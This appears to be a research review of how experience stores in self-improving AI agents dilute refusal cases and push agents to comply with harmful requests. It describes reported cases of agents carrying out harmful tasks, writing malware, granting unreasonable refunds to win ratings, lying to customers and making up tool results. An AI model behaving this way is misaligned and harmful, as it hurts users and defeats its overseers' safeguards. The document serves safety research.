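# Correcting class-prior drift in the experience stores of self-improving agents

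## Experience stores, refusal cases and class priors

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by taking actions, such as clicking on a web page or sending an email, and reading the results. Some agents improve without retraining. After each task, they save a record of it to an external memory called an experience store. Before later tasks, they look up the records that seem relevant and read them along with the new request.

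Most requests are ordinary work, so most of the store shows the agent completing tasks. For a few requests, the agent should instead refuse, stop partway or ask a person first. An episode of this kind is a refusal case. If refusal cases shrink to a tiny share of the store, the agent may rarely see an example of holding back when it needs one. Some statistical tools for rare and shifting classes look applicable here, but it is much less clear whether they work on an agent's memory and how many fewer tasks the agent would complete if they were used.

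### The memory loop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, give a compact notation for the loop. When the agent finishes a task it leaves a trajectory τ, the full sequence of what it observed and did, along with feedback r on how the task went. From the pair (τ, r) the system distils a short experience unit E and adds it to the store M = {E₁, …, Eₙ}. When a new request x arrives, a retriever picks a subset M(x) of the store and the system pastes it into the prompt next to the request. The model then produces its output y:

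y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here π_θ is the language model with weights θ, and the square brackets mean that the request and the memories enter the prompt together. The weights never change, so if the agent handles the same request differently in January and June, in the same surroundings, the difference must come through M(x) or from random variation in sampling. The composition of the store therefore matters, and the store is an attractive place to intervene because an engineer can delete or rerank entries in minutes, without a training run.

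In what Zhao and colleagues call the offline setting, the developers fill the store M and freeze it before the agent starts work. In the online setting, the agent keeps adding to M while it works.

### Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank

Most of the evidence on safety in such agents comes from two systems. The first, introduced in *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), stores workflows, which are routines that recur across tasks. Each workflow has a short description of its goal and a list of steps, and each step contains a description of the page, the reasoning behind the next move and an executable action. The extraction prompt instructs the model to replace particulars with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a placeholder for any product name. Workflows can build on each other. On a map website, the agent first learned a routine for finding a place by its name,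 then used it as the opening steps of a routine for looking up the place's zip code.

Agent Workflow Memory can run online or offline. Online, it extracts workflows only from attempts that a language model judges successful. Wang and colleagues tested this version with GPT-4 on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites. It completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous agent. Zhao and colleagues used the offline version. They extracted workflows from the WebArena tasks and froze the store before testing the agent on harmful requests, so the safety results for Agent Workflow Memory come from a fixed store.

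ReasoningBank is the example of a growing store, because it appends new entries and never merges or deletes old ones. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed it to keep general lessons from both failures and successes. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. A typical title from the household version that Zhao and colleagues ran is "Locate the Target Object Before Interaction". One attempt at a task yields at most three entries. For retrieval, the system turns each request into a numerical vector (an embedding) and finds the past requests whose vectors are closest to that of the new request.

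On a 684-task subset of WebArena, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%. On the shopping tasks, retrieving one past experience raised the success rate from 39.0% to 49.7%, but retrieving two raised it only to 46.0%, and four to 44.4%. Ouyang and colleagues therefore retrieve just one by default. This limit has nothing to do with safety, but it means that including a memory of a refusal leaves less room for other memories.

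Both systems depend on a judge whose categories fit refusals badly. The ReasoningBank prompt describes three kinds of web task (finding information, navigating to a page, changing content) and requires a verdict of success or failure on each attempt. It has no category for correct refusals. A judge using it would probably mark a correct refusal as a failure because the user's task did not get done, though Ouyang and colleagues do not report testing this.

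It is unclear how much these systems help newer models. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, re-ran both with GPT-5-mini, three times each. The agent completed 54.8% of WebArena tasks without memory, 54.1% with Agent Workflow Memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.23). The usual task order runs roughly from easy to hard, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled it, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain became a 4.5-point loss. Any correction for safety will reduce the number of completed tasks, and judging by these results, memory may not add many to begin with.

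### Stream share, store share and retrieved share

A class prior is the share of a population that belongs to a given class. It is called "prior" because it is the probability one would give that class before looking at an individual case. Suppose an office agent handles a company's email, invoices and files, and 1 request in 100 is a refusal case, such as an instruction to send the staff's salary records to an outside address. Before reading a request, one should put the chance that it is a refusal case at 1%. The other class, ordinary tasks, has a prior of 99%.

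There are three populations in which to count, and the answer can differ in each.

The **stream share** is the share of incoming requests that are refusal cases. It depends on the users, and for the office agent it is 1%.

The **store share** is the share of refusal cases among the entries in M. If the agent starts with an empty store and saves one entry per request, this is also 1%. If the developers instead start the store with 100 hand-picked entries, 20 of them refusal cases, then after 1,000 requests it holds 1,100 entries, 30 of them refusal cases. The store share has fallen from 20% to 2.7%, although the mix of requests has stayed the same. This kind of change, in either the store share or the retrieved share, is class-prior drift. The store share also depends on how many entries each request yields. If every ordinary task yields three entries and every refusal case yields one, an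 initially empty store has 10 refusal entries among 2,980 after 1,000 requests, or 0.34%.

The **retrieved share** is the share of refusal cases among the entries in M(x), which are the ones that reach the prompt. Of the three shares, only this one can affect the agent's behaviour directly. In the original design of Agent Workflow Memory, as Ye and colleagues describe it, every workflow goes into the prompt, so the retrieved share equals the store share. In ReasoningBank the two can differ widely. With a single retrieved experience, the retrieved share for any one request is either 0% or 100%, and only an average over many requests can fall in between.

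If a retriever picked three entries at random from a store with 1% refusal cases, about 3% of prompts would contain at least one (1 − 0.99³). Real retrievers pick by similarity, which could raise or lower that figure. A request to email the salary file might bring up an earlier refusal to do the same thing, even if that refusal is one entry in ten thousand. Or it might bring up three cases where the agent properly sent the salary file to the payroll department. The share of refusals in the store is not enough to predict which of these will happen.

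### The request and the recorded behaviour

The classes so far describe requests. A stored entry also records what the agent did, which is separate from the request's class. In the table below, "harmful" means any request that the agent should have refused, stopped or asked about.

| | Agent refused, stopped or asked | Agent carried out the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Refusal case, stored as a refusal memory | Refusal case, stored as an execution memory |
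| **Benign request** | Ordinary task, wrongly refused | Ordinary task, stored as an execution memory |

The top right cell causes the problem. When the office agent sends the salary records to an outside address, the episode is still a refusal case, because refusing was the right response, but the stored entry shows the agent complying. If the agent meets 10 refusal cases in 1,000 requests and carries out 4 of them, a store with one entry per request contains 1% refusal cases but only 0.6% refusal memories. An engineer who gave all ten entries extra weight based only on the request label would be promoting four examples of the behaviour that the correction was supposed to prevent.

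The distinction also affects measured behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran ReasoningBank agents on a mixture of benign tasks and 50 harmful ones, and controlled whether the memories of the harmful tasks recorded only refusals, only executions, or both. Memories of only executions made the agents carry out more harmful requests later. Memories that included refusals kept that number low, but the agents did somewhat worse on benign tasks. All these memories came from refusal cases, so counting refusal cases would not have predicted the difference.

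The bottom left cell also needs its own label. It holds benign requests that the agent refused, which are not refusal memories in the sense used here because the refusals were mistakes. Storing them with the correct refusals may well teach the agent to refuse more benign requests.

### Attack success, refusal and over-refusal

Three rates describe how an agent behaves on test requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the agent carries out, the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it refuses, and the over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that it refuses. An agent that refuses everything is useless but scores perfectly on the first two rates, so they mean little without the third.

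The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can try to comply with a harmful request and fail. *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark that includes requests to write malicious software, reports the refusal rate separately from the quality of the harmful code. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used it to test a coding agent that had built up a memory from earlier programming tasks. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1, 5, 8 or 10, where 0 is a clear refusal, 1 is irrelevant or completely wrong code, and 10 is working malware. The refusal rate, the share of answers scored 0, was 54.4% and the attack success rate was 20.6%, which leaves a quarter of the answers in neither group. If a study reports only attack success, readers can miss that an agent has stopped refusing but is still bad at the task. A more capable model with the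 same memory might succeed where that agent failed.

Over-refusal is the weakest of the three measurements in the agent studies. Zhao and colleagues took a fall in the success rate on benign tasks, after refusal memories entered the store, as a sign of over-refusal, rather than counting refusals of benign requests directly. That is a reasonable reading, but an agent can also fail a benign task by pressing the wrong button. The success rate measures the total loss in completed tasks, which a user would notice, but not how much of that loss is due to refusals.

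### Three proposed corrections

Label-shift estimation uses a classifier's outputs on recent, unlabelled requests to estimate what share are refusal cases. It assumes that the classes have changed in frequency but not in content. Importance reweighting weights each entry by the target frequency of its class divided by that class's actual frequency. If 1% of a store's entries are refusal cases and the target is 10%, each refusal case gets a weight of 10 and each ordinary task a weight of about 0.91. Stratified retention reserves part of a limited-size store for each class, so that a large number of ordinary tasks cannot displace the rare refusal cases.

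The first correction deals only with requests, because an incoming request has no recorded behaviour yet. The other two act on stored entries, so they need both labels from the table.

We found no study that tests label-shift estimation on an agent's experience store. The closest work is on retention. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) takes methods for managing a limited buffer of past examples from continual learning, which trains models on a changing sequence of tasks, and applies them to an agent's store in experiments on simulated household tasks. It also notes that a retrieval index usually covers a collection that people have curated, whereas an agent's store grows out of the agent's own behaviour. This difference makes results from classifiers hard to apply to agents' stores. If the office agent starts carrying out requests that it used to refuse, the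 next entries in its store will record that.

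## How refusal cases become a smaller share of memory

An episode can influence a later task only if the system saves it, keeps it once the store is full, and retrieves it for a new request. Refusal cases can make up a smaller share of episodes after each step, even if users keep sending them at the same rate.

### Writing

Many systems save an episode only if it counts as a success. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, attribute this rule to existing memory systems and set out to replace it:

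M⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = M⁽ᵗ⁾ ∪ {(q⁽ᵗ⁾, s⁽ᵗ⁾) | r_task⁽ᵗ⁾ > δ}

Here M⁽ᵗ⁾ is the store at step t, q⁽ᵗ⁾ is the request, s⁽ᵗ⁾ is its strategy, r_task is a score for task success and δ is a threshold. The rule's only condition is a minimum score for task success.

If the judge tends to mark correct refusals as failures, few of them get in. Suppose it approves 80% of executions but only 20% of refusals. The office agent handles 1,000 requests, 10 of them refusal cases, and correctly refuses all ten. It saves 2 refusals and 792 ordinary tasks, so the store share is 2 in 794, or about 0.25%. The stream share was 1%. In general, if s is the stream share and p_R and p_E are the pass rates for refusals and executions,

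store share = s·p_R / (s·p_R + (1 − s)·p_E)

When refusal cases are rare, their share of memory is close to s × p_R/p_E, so only the ratio of the two pass rates matters. A stricter judge that approved 40% of executions and 10% of refusals would leave the same 0.25% share.

The 80% approval rate is realistic. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents on GPT-4o-mini: one queried health records, one planned driving routes a few seconds ahead and one classified network attacks. They compared saving every episode with saving only those that a language model approved. The final store sizes imply that the model approved about 77%, 50% and 82% of episodes. Its approval was lenient, since the health-records agent got only 31% of its tasks right. None of the three tasks involves refusing harmful requests, so the 20% approval rate for refusals is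 a guess.

The result changes if the agent mistakenly carries out 4 of the 10 refusal cases and the judge treats those like any other execution. On average, the store then gains 3.2 executions and 1.2 refusals from the ten cases. Refusal cases make up 0.55% of the store, more than twice their previous share, but nearly three quarters of them show the agent complying. Memories of the agent refusing fall to 0.15% of the store. An engineer who tracked only the share of refusal cases would think the store had improved.

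Ouyang and colleagues put no such filter in ReasoningBank, so a refusal that the judge marks as a failure can still enter memory. But it would enter as a lesson about what went wrong, which may be worse than leaving it out.

### Does the store fill up with bad strategies?

A filter with fixed pass rates lowers the share of refusal cases only to a certain level. After a million requests, they still make up 0.25% of the office agent's store. If the developers start the store with 100 entries, 20 of them refusal cases, the share drops to 2.5% after 1,000 requests and 0.5% after 10,000, then levels off just above 0.25%.

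Cheng and colleagues make a stronger claim. They say that a memory "misevolves" when task success holds steady or rises while trustworthiness falls:

d/dt E[r_task] ≥ 0 while d/dt E[r_trust] < 0

They then suggest that, in the extreme case, low-trust strategies take over the store. These are shortcuts that raise the task score but are unsafe or unreliable, and S_toxic is the set of them:

lim P(s ∈ S_toxic | M⁽ᵗ⁾) → 1 as t → ∞

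They do not derive the 100% limit, and it does not follow from the saving rule. Suppose that 5% of the strategies the agent tries are low-trust, and that 90% of those pass the threshold, compared with 60% of the sound ones. Out of every 100 attempts, the store gains 4.5 low-trust strategies and 57 sound ones, so the low-trust share settles at 7.3%, which is above 5% but far below 100%. The share could reach 100% only if no sound strategy ever passed, or if the store changed which strategies the agent tries next.

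The misevolution condition describes the agent's behaviour, not the contents of the store, so it does not help either. An agent can become less trustworthy while the mix of entries stays the same, for instance by retrieving more of them.

The results in *TAME* are mixed. Cheng and colleagues gave agents streams of ordinary tasks and tested them at intervals on safety, privacy, truthfulness and similar qualities. With ReasoningBank on Qwen3-32B, the overall trust score fell from 55.0% to 50.7% over 2,150 mathematics problems but barely changed in science (80.2% to 79.9%). With GPT-5.2, it fell from 75.8% to 58.1% after 500 tool-use tasks, while the safety score in coding rose from 86.3% to 89.8%. These runs are too short to rule out a limit, but they do not show a general decline towards one. Cheng and colleagues also did not count how many stored strategies were low-trust.

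### Eviction

Storage and search cost money, so some systems cap the store. The simplest rule is first-in, first-out, where each new entry replaces the oldest one. With 500 slots and a 1% share among saved entries, the store holds about 5 refusal cases, and the chance that it holds none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. That chance rises to 29% at the 0.25% share that the filter left, and to 61% at a 0.1% share.

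First-in, first-out does not lower the share on average, but it lets the number of refusal cases vary by chance. It also deletes the entries the developers put in at the start. The 20 hand-picked refusal cases would all be gone after 500 new entries, which the office agent saves in about 630 requests. These figures assume that refusal cases arrive independently. If one attacker tries ten variants in an afternoon and then nobody tries anything for months, the store will be without refusal cases more often than estimated.

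Rules that favor frequently used entries are more likely to delete rare cases. One rule that Xiong and colleagues tested deletes entries that were rarely retrieved in a recent period. It shrank the health-records store from 1,881 entries to 379 and lowered accuracy by only about one point, which is a good result for ordinary work. But a refusal memory that is relevant to one request in 1,000 has a 61% chance of going unused for 500 requests, and a rule that deletes unused entries over that period would then remove it.

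Under their other rule, once the retriever has picked an entry often enough, the system averages the scores of the tasks that used it and deletes the entry if the average is low. If a refusal memory leads the agent to correctly refuse a harmful request, but the judge scores that refusal as a failure, the memory's average falls and the system may delete it. Xiong and colleagues did not test refusals, but they did find that the rule's effect depends heavily on the judge. For the network agent, the rule raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the judge could check the right answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the judge was a language model.

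The retention score in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* has a similar problem. It favours successful, frequently used entries and penalises old, unused and failed ones, so it may penalise correct refusals that were recorded as failures. Penalising failures helped in a stress test where three useless failed entries followed every real one. Under first-in, first-out deletion, the useless entries pushed out useful ones, and the share of retrieved entries that were relevant fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. A tuned version of the score kept that share near 17%.

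The same experiments also give a reason for doubt, because ordinary household tasks produced no measurable crowding-out over 100 to 200 episodes without the added noise. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does report displacement without added noise, in an agent that kept a limited collection of skills. When the agent's tasks shifted from geometry to number theory, new skills overwrote geometry skills that had been useful. An office agent that went several months without a refusal case could lose its stored refusal cases in much the same way, unless its store reserved some slots for them.

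### Retrieval

The store share is an average over everything the agent has ever done, but the retriever selects only from entries close to the current request. Suppose someone asks the office agent to send the salary file to an outside accountant. This request is borderline because it resembles both legitimate payroll work and the leaks the agent should refuse.

A store of 100,000 entries might contain 1% refusal cases. If 2% of refusal cases but only 0.1% of ordinary tasks lie close to this request, its neighbours are 20 refusal cases and 99 ordinary tasks, so about 17% of them are refusal cases. If refusal cases make up only 0.1% of the store, the neighbours are 2 refusal cases and about 100 ordinary tasks, so the share falls to about 2%.

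This is Bayes' rule. Let π be the store share, and let k be the fraction of refusal cases near the request divided by the fraction of ordinary tasks near it. In the example, k is 20. Then

local share = πk / (πk + 1 − π)

The table gives the local share for three values of k, and the chance that at least one of three retrieved entries is a refusal case if the retriever effectively draws them at random from the neighbours. Zhao and colleagues also retrieved three entries, but by similarity.

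| Density ratio k | Local share, store share 1% | Local share, store share 0.1% | At least one in three, store share 1% | At least one in three, store share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no relation to past refusal cases) | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 20 (borderline) | 17% | 2% | 42% | 6% |
| 1,000 (near-copy of past refusal cases) | 91% | 50% | 99.9% | 88% |

A tenfold dilution does little harm when the request is nearly a copy of something the agent has seen before. For the borderline request, it cuts the chance of seeing any refusal case from 42% to 6%. The filter from the earlier example, which reduced the store share from 1% to 0.25%, would cut the local share from 17% to about 5%. The values of k are made up, but someone with access to an agent's store could measure them by embedding the entries and counting neighbours.

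The local share can also fall sharply while the store share hardly changes. Suppose the office agent properly sends the salary file to the payroll department 1,000 times, and all of these entries land near the accountant's request. The store share falls from 1% to 0.99%. Near the request, 20 of the 1,119 entries are now refusal cases, so the local share has fallen from 17% to 1.8%, which a dashboard of the store share would not show.

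Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new request resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This pattern, which they call experience-following, appeared in all three agents. If it also holds for refusals, a very similar execution memory could make the agent more likely to comply when it should be careful.

### The feedback loop

The calculations so far treat the agent's behaviour as fixed. In practice, an agent that sees fewer refusals may refuse less. It then saves more executions and fewer refusals, which makes the next refusal less likely.

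Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a loop of this kind. Software sends police to neighbourhoods with more recorded crime, and the officers record crime only where they go. They modelled this as an urn with balls of two colours. At each step, one draws a ball at random, puts it back and sometimes adds another of the same colour. If one colour gains extra balls even slightly more often, its share tends to 100%. When two neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the model ends up sending all the patrols to the one with the 11% rate. If residents also report crimes, regardless of where the police are, that neighbourhood's share settles below 100%.

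The same mathematics applies to an agent's memories of harmful requests, with refusals as one colour and executions as the other. Suppose that each time a harmful request comes in, the agent retrieves one memory of an earlier harmful request, chosen at random. Sometimes it copies what that memory shows. Otherwise it falls back on its training, which makes it refuse 90% of the time. As before, the judge approves 20% of refusals and 80% of executions. In the long run, the model gives:

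| How often the agent copies the memory | Refusals among saved memories of harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 69% | 90% |
| Half the time | 25% | 58% |
| 80% of the time | 7% | 24% |
| Always | 0% | 0% |

These numbers come from a model, and nobody has measured them in an agent. They show that a limit like the one in *TAME* can hold only if the agent copies its memory every time and the judge favours the bad entries. Any independent source of refusals, such as the language model's training, keeps the share of refusal cases above zero, just as the residents' reports do.

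The decline in refusals depends as much on the judge as on the copying. If the judge approved refusals and executions equally often, the agent would keep refusing 90% of harmful requests at any copying rate below 100%. The loop would also be slow in a store that never deletes anything, because each new entry would be a smaller fraction of the total than the one before.

Some evidence for this type of loop comes from outside refusals. Xiong and colleagues compared their driving agent with a version whose memories contained the correct routes instead of the agent's own. When the agent saved everything, or everything the language model approved, it fell further behind that version over time because it was copying its own errors and saving the copies. When a judge checked its output against the right answers, the gap closed.

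The experiments do not test the feedback loop for refusals. In the longest run by Zhao and colleagues, the attack success rate of a Qwen3-32B agent rose from about 52% to just over 55% across more than 800 tasks, but only benign tasks went into the store. When the researchers added memories of harmful tasks, they set the mix of refusals and executions by hand, so the agent's own choices could not change it.

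Shao and colleagues let an agent's choices feed back into its memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that, some time after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun treating refunds as a way to get good ratings. Dilution would be more gradual, because each new entry in the urn model changes the share of refusal cases only slightly.

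## Does dilution explain why agents with memory refuse less?

Published experiments suggest that dilution is mostly not why agents with memory refuse less. Agents with an experience store carry out more harmful requests than the same agents without one, but in the broadest set of experiments, the stores never contained a refusal case, so there was nothing to dilute. The stored examples of completed tasks seem to cause most of the increase themselves. Some of the increase comes from agents getting better at their work, and in one simulation a single rewarded mistake may have been enough to cause it.

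### Memories of harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues let agents built on seven language models collect memories from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests from three test sets. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for an agent that operates a web browser, including click fraud and setting up fake identities. Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of risk, and they used its 657 web-related cases. SafeAgentBench supplied 269 hazardous instructions for a simulated household robot, such as pouring water on an alarm clock and turning it on.

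The memories came from WebArena for the web tests and from 269 harmless chores for the household tests. The agents retrieved three entries at each step, and GPT-4o judged whether they had carried out the harmful request. The table shows attack success rates (%) without memory and with a frozen store of workflows.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
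| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates went up. The average rise was 11.9 points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench.

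A growing store gave similar results. With ReasoningBank, the agents worked through 106 forum tasks or the 269 chores, and the researchers repeated the safety tests every 10 or 20 tasks. Attack success jumped early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level.

### What each explanation predicts

Under the dilution explanation, an agent refuses less as refusal cases become a smaller share of its memory. In these runs, that share was 0% after both the first task and the last.

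The baseline further weakens the dilution explanation. Zhao and colleagues compared each agent with a version that had no memory, and therefore no stored refusals. If execution memories only took up room, an agent with a store full of them would behave just like the agent without memory. Dilution can remove the benefit of stored refusals, but it cannot make an agent less safe than it was with no memory.

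Harmless tasks can also leave some caution in the store. Ye and colleagues read the memories of their own ReasoningBank agents and found that memories about asking the user for confirmation appeared 26 times in three runs of WebArena. Another agent failed a shopping task because it gave medical advice on teeth grinding instead of finding a mouth guard, and it then stored a lesson about gathering the patient's details first. The share of such entries could fall over time, but that would not explain the lower refusal rates in the table, because the agents without memory had no such entries at all.

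Other explanations fit better, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Attack success with no refusal cases in the store | Course over time | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution: refusal memories become rarer | Same as without memory | Gradual rise as the store grows | Fall |
| Execution bias: examples of acting push the agent to act | Higher | Early jump, then level | Fall |
| Competence: the agent fails less often at what it attempts | Higher | Follows the agent's skill | Unchanged |
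| Rewarded mistake: the agent copies one bad episode | Higher only after the mistake | Sudden, and at different times in different runs | Fall for similar requests |
| Prompt length: any added text weakens refusal | Higher | Early jump, then level | Fall |

The early jump and plateau fit execution bias well. An agent that retrieves three entries has three execution memories in its prompt almost from the start, and later additions to the store change only which three it sees. A longer prompt would produce the same curve, so an experiment is needed to separate the two explanations.

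### Execution memories and prompt length

Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with filler of matching length in the system instructions. GPT-4o wrote the filler, which mostly paraphrased the existing instructions. Across the five models given this control, the average attack success rate on BrowserART was 41.2% without memory, 53.4% with memories and 42.6% with filler. On SafeAgentBench, the three figures were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. Length alone therefore explains little or none of the rise.

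The control is imperfect because it changed more than the content. The household prompt with memories also instructed the agent to discuss whether to use each entry before planning, and the filler had no such step. A stricter control would keep the format and replace the memories with irrelevant ones.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, ran a similar control for a different failure. They gave agents memories of a user's personal habits and then a professional task unrelated to those habits. For example, when a user who skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent picks "quick" validation over "comprehensive". Across eight models, biased memories pushed 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value, while neutral memories of similar length and format did so for 5% to 12%. Most of the difference came from the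 content of the memories, which supports the same reading of the refusal results.

The number of memories also matters. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o retrieve more entries, its attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose. In the household tests, Qwen3-14B did worse with seven or nine entries than with one or three. The share of refusal cases was 0% in all these conditions, so it cannot account for the differences.

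They also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output by combining the model's attention weights with gradients. In three Qwen3 models, the influence of the memories stayed high through the later layers, while that of the filler dropped. This shows that the models used the memories, but it is weaker evidence than the control because the models would presumably use them on harmless tasks too.

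A simple model shows how execution bias differs from dilution. Let E be the number of execution memories in the prompt, R the number of refusal memories, and p the chance that the agent carries out a harmful request. Suppose that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bE − cR

where a reflects the agent's behaviour without memory, and b and c are the effects of one execution memory and one refusal memory. Pure dilution means that b is zero. With ReasoningBank, GPT-4o went from 37% to 51% on BrowserART. If all three retrieved entries were execution memories, that makes b about 0.19.

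If a refusal memory replaces one of the three, the rate returns to 37% only if c is twice b, so that the refusal offsets the two remaining executions. Nobody has fitted this model to an agent, and the third entry probably adds less than the first. Still, the model shows why refusal memories can help even if their absence did not cause the problem. Each one also displaces an execution memory when the prompt has a fixed number of slots. Zhao and colleagues found that adding refusal memories held attack success down, but this does not show that dilution had raised it.

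### How much of the rise is competence?

Memory can also raise the attack success rate by making an agent better at tasks it already attempts, without making it any more willing.

To see how common this was, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators examine cases where memory had flipped a response from safe to unsafe. The annotators assigned each case one main cause:

- **Sensitive execution.** The memory describes an action that is harmless in most settings but dangerous in this one. One entry recommended activating key components such as lighting. The agent then lit a candle and put it in a cabinet.
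- **Standard execution.** The memory gives a general routine for finishing tasks. With an entry about following a sequence of steps, the agent opened a cabinet and broke a window as instructed.
- **Format recovery.** The memory mainly helps the agent produce a plan in a usable format, which it had failed to do before.

| Share of flips, range across seven models | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
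| Sensitive execution | 30–61% | 37–53% |
| Standard execution | 39–57% | 19–43% |
| Format recovery | 0–17% | 18–39% |

Format recovery is the clearest case of added competence. It was a minor factor in the browser tests but a large one in the household tests, where it accounted for 39% of the flips for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The starting rates also suggest that the household test partly measures skill. On BrowserART without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the seven models and Qwen3-8B the highest. On SafeAgentBench, Claude had the highest rate, at 30.1%, and Qwen3-8B the lowest, at 15.6%. Qwen3-8B probably scored low there because it often failed to produce a workable plan, since it is unlikely to have been the most careful model in the household and the least careful on the web.

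The coding may understate competence, because a general routine can also help an agent that was already trying to comply. It also had no category for chance. The agents sampled their answers with some randomness, so a few would flip between two runs even if nothing else changed.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many responses flipped in each direction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SafeAgentBench, the percentages are consistent with 36 flips from safe to unsafe, but the number of unsafe responses rose by only 18. If the annotators coded every flip, another 18 responses must have gone from unsafe to safe. For Qwen3-235B, the same arithmetic gives 31 flips from safe to unsafe and 24 from unsafe to safe. Some of the flips that the annotators attributed to memory were probably noise.

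### A coding agent that stopped refusing

Competence cannot explain the sharpest fall in refusals. Shao and colleagues built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B and had it work through 50 ordinary software problems three times, distilling strategies as it went. Afterward, its refusal rate on the 160 requests for malicious code from *RedCode* fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

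In whole numbers, the agent refused 159 requests before it had the memory and 87 after, while its successes rose from 1 to 33. Before the memory, every answer was either a refusal or a success, so there were no failed attempts for better skills to fix, and all of the new successes must have come from requests the agent used to refuse. Memory probably did make it more skilful, since its success rate on 50 software problems rose from 46% to 60%, but that skill could help with these requests only once the agent stopped refusing them.

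Dilution does not explain this result either, because the memory came entirely from ordinary programming. Execution bias could explain it, but so could a change in the instructions. Before the memory was added, the system prompt only called the model a helpful coding assistant. The later version also encouraged it to use strategies and memories from earlier successful tasks to complete the current one. That addition may have caused some of the drop in refusals, and running the model with the new prompt and an empty memory would show how much. The prompt's wording clearly has some effect, since an instruction to treat the memories only as references restored some of the lost refusals.

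A second experiment gave a similar result with another memory system. After Qwen2.5-72B built a memory from a standard set of programming exercises, its refusal rate on the same 160 requests fell from 46.3% to 11.9%, and attack success rose from 53.1% to 75.0%. Again, there were almost no failed attempts before the agent built its memory.

The refusal rate before self-improvement varied between experiments. In a separate experiment on workflows, Shao and colleagues tested the same model on the same requests before any self-improvement, and it refused only 36.3%. The set-up around the model presumably explains the ten-point difference. This difference is much smaller than the fall that followed, but it is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution.

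The experiments also included tasks where the agent should have stopped for a reason other than harm. In 30 cases, the tool the agent needed did not work. With about 1,300 planning records in memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B made up a result in 22 cases, compared with 19 without memory. GPT-4.1 did so in 21, compared with 18. Three extra cases out of 30 are weak evidence, though execution bias would predict an increase for both models.

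### One rewarded mistake

The simulated customer-service agent collapsed around round 60, after a single highly rated refund. Dilution can't explain such a sudden change, but the agent's prompt may. Before each reply, the agent saw past cases and the historical success rate of every available action. If it had seldom given refunds before, one highly rated refund could have moved their success rate close to 100%, and the agent would have seen a strong recommendation based on almost no data.

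There are two reasons for caution. Shao and colleagues tested only ten requests at each checkpoint, so each answer moved the rate by ten percentage points. The ratings may also have been unrealistic, because the rating prompt in their appendix instructs the simulated customer to give high scores only when the agent lies about a product. If this run used that prompt, the agent learned from much worse feedback than most real customers would give.

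A more controlled version used memories written by hand. It had 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with three recorded successes and three failures in each. Without memory, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe answer. With memory, the judge in one run marked 39 of 40 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as unsafe, and 14 of 40 from GPT-5.

These memories often included the right behaviour. In one service case, a customer only asked about the exchange policy. The memory contained earlier attempts to explain the policy but listed them as failures because they had received low ratings. It listed refunds as successes, and the agent gave a refund. More copies of the explanation would not have helped if each one still counted as a failure.

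A single entry can also spread to other tasks without any harmful request. Ye and colleagues describe map tasks where the website did not load a route. The agent estimated the driving time from the straight-line (haversine) distance and sometimes got the right answer. The agent stored this trick and began using it on other tasks. The earlier the trick entered memory in a given run, the more often the agent retrieved it later.

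Dabas and colleagues varied the fraction of biased memories from 0% to 100% and found that a small fraction could produce nearly the maximum effect. Each set had five or six memories, so the smallest fraction above zero was about one in six. That is much larger than one in a thousand, but the result shows that the effect need not be proportional to the share. One bad entry among three retrieved might do much of the harm that three bad entries would.

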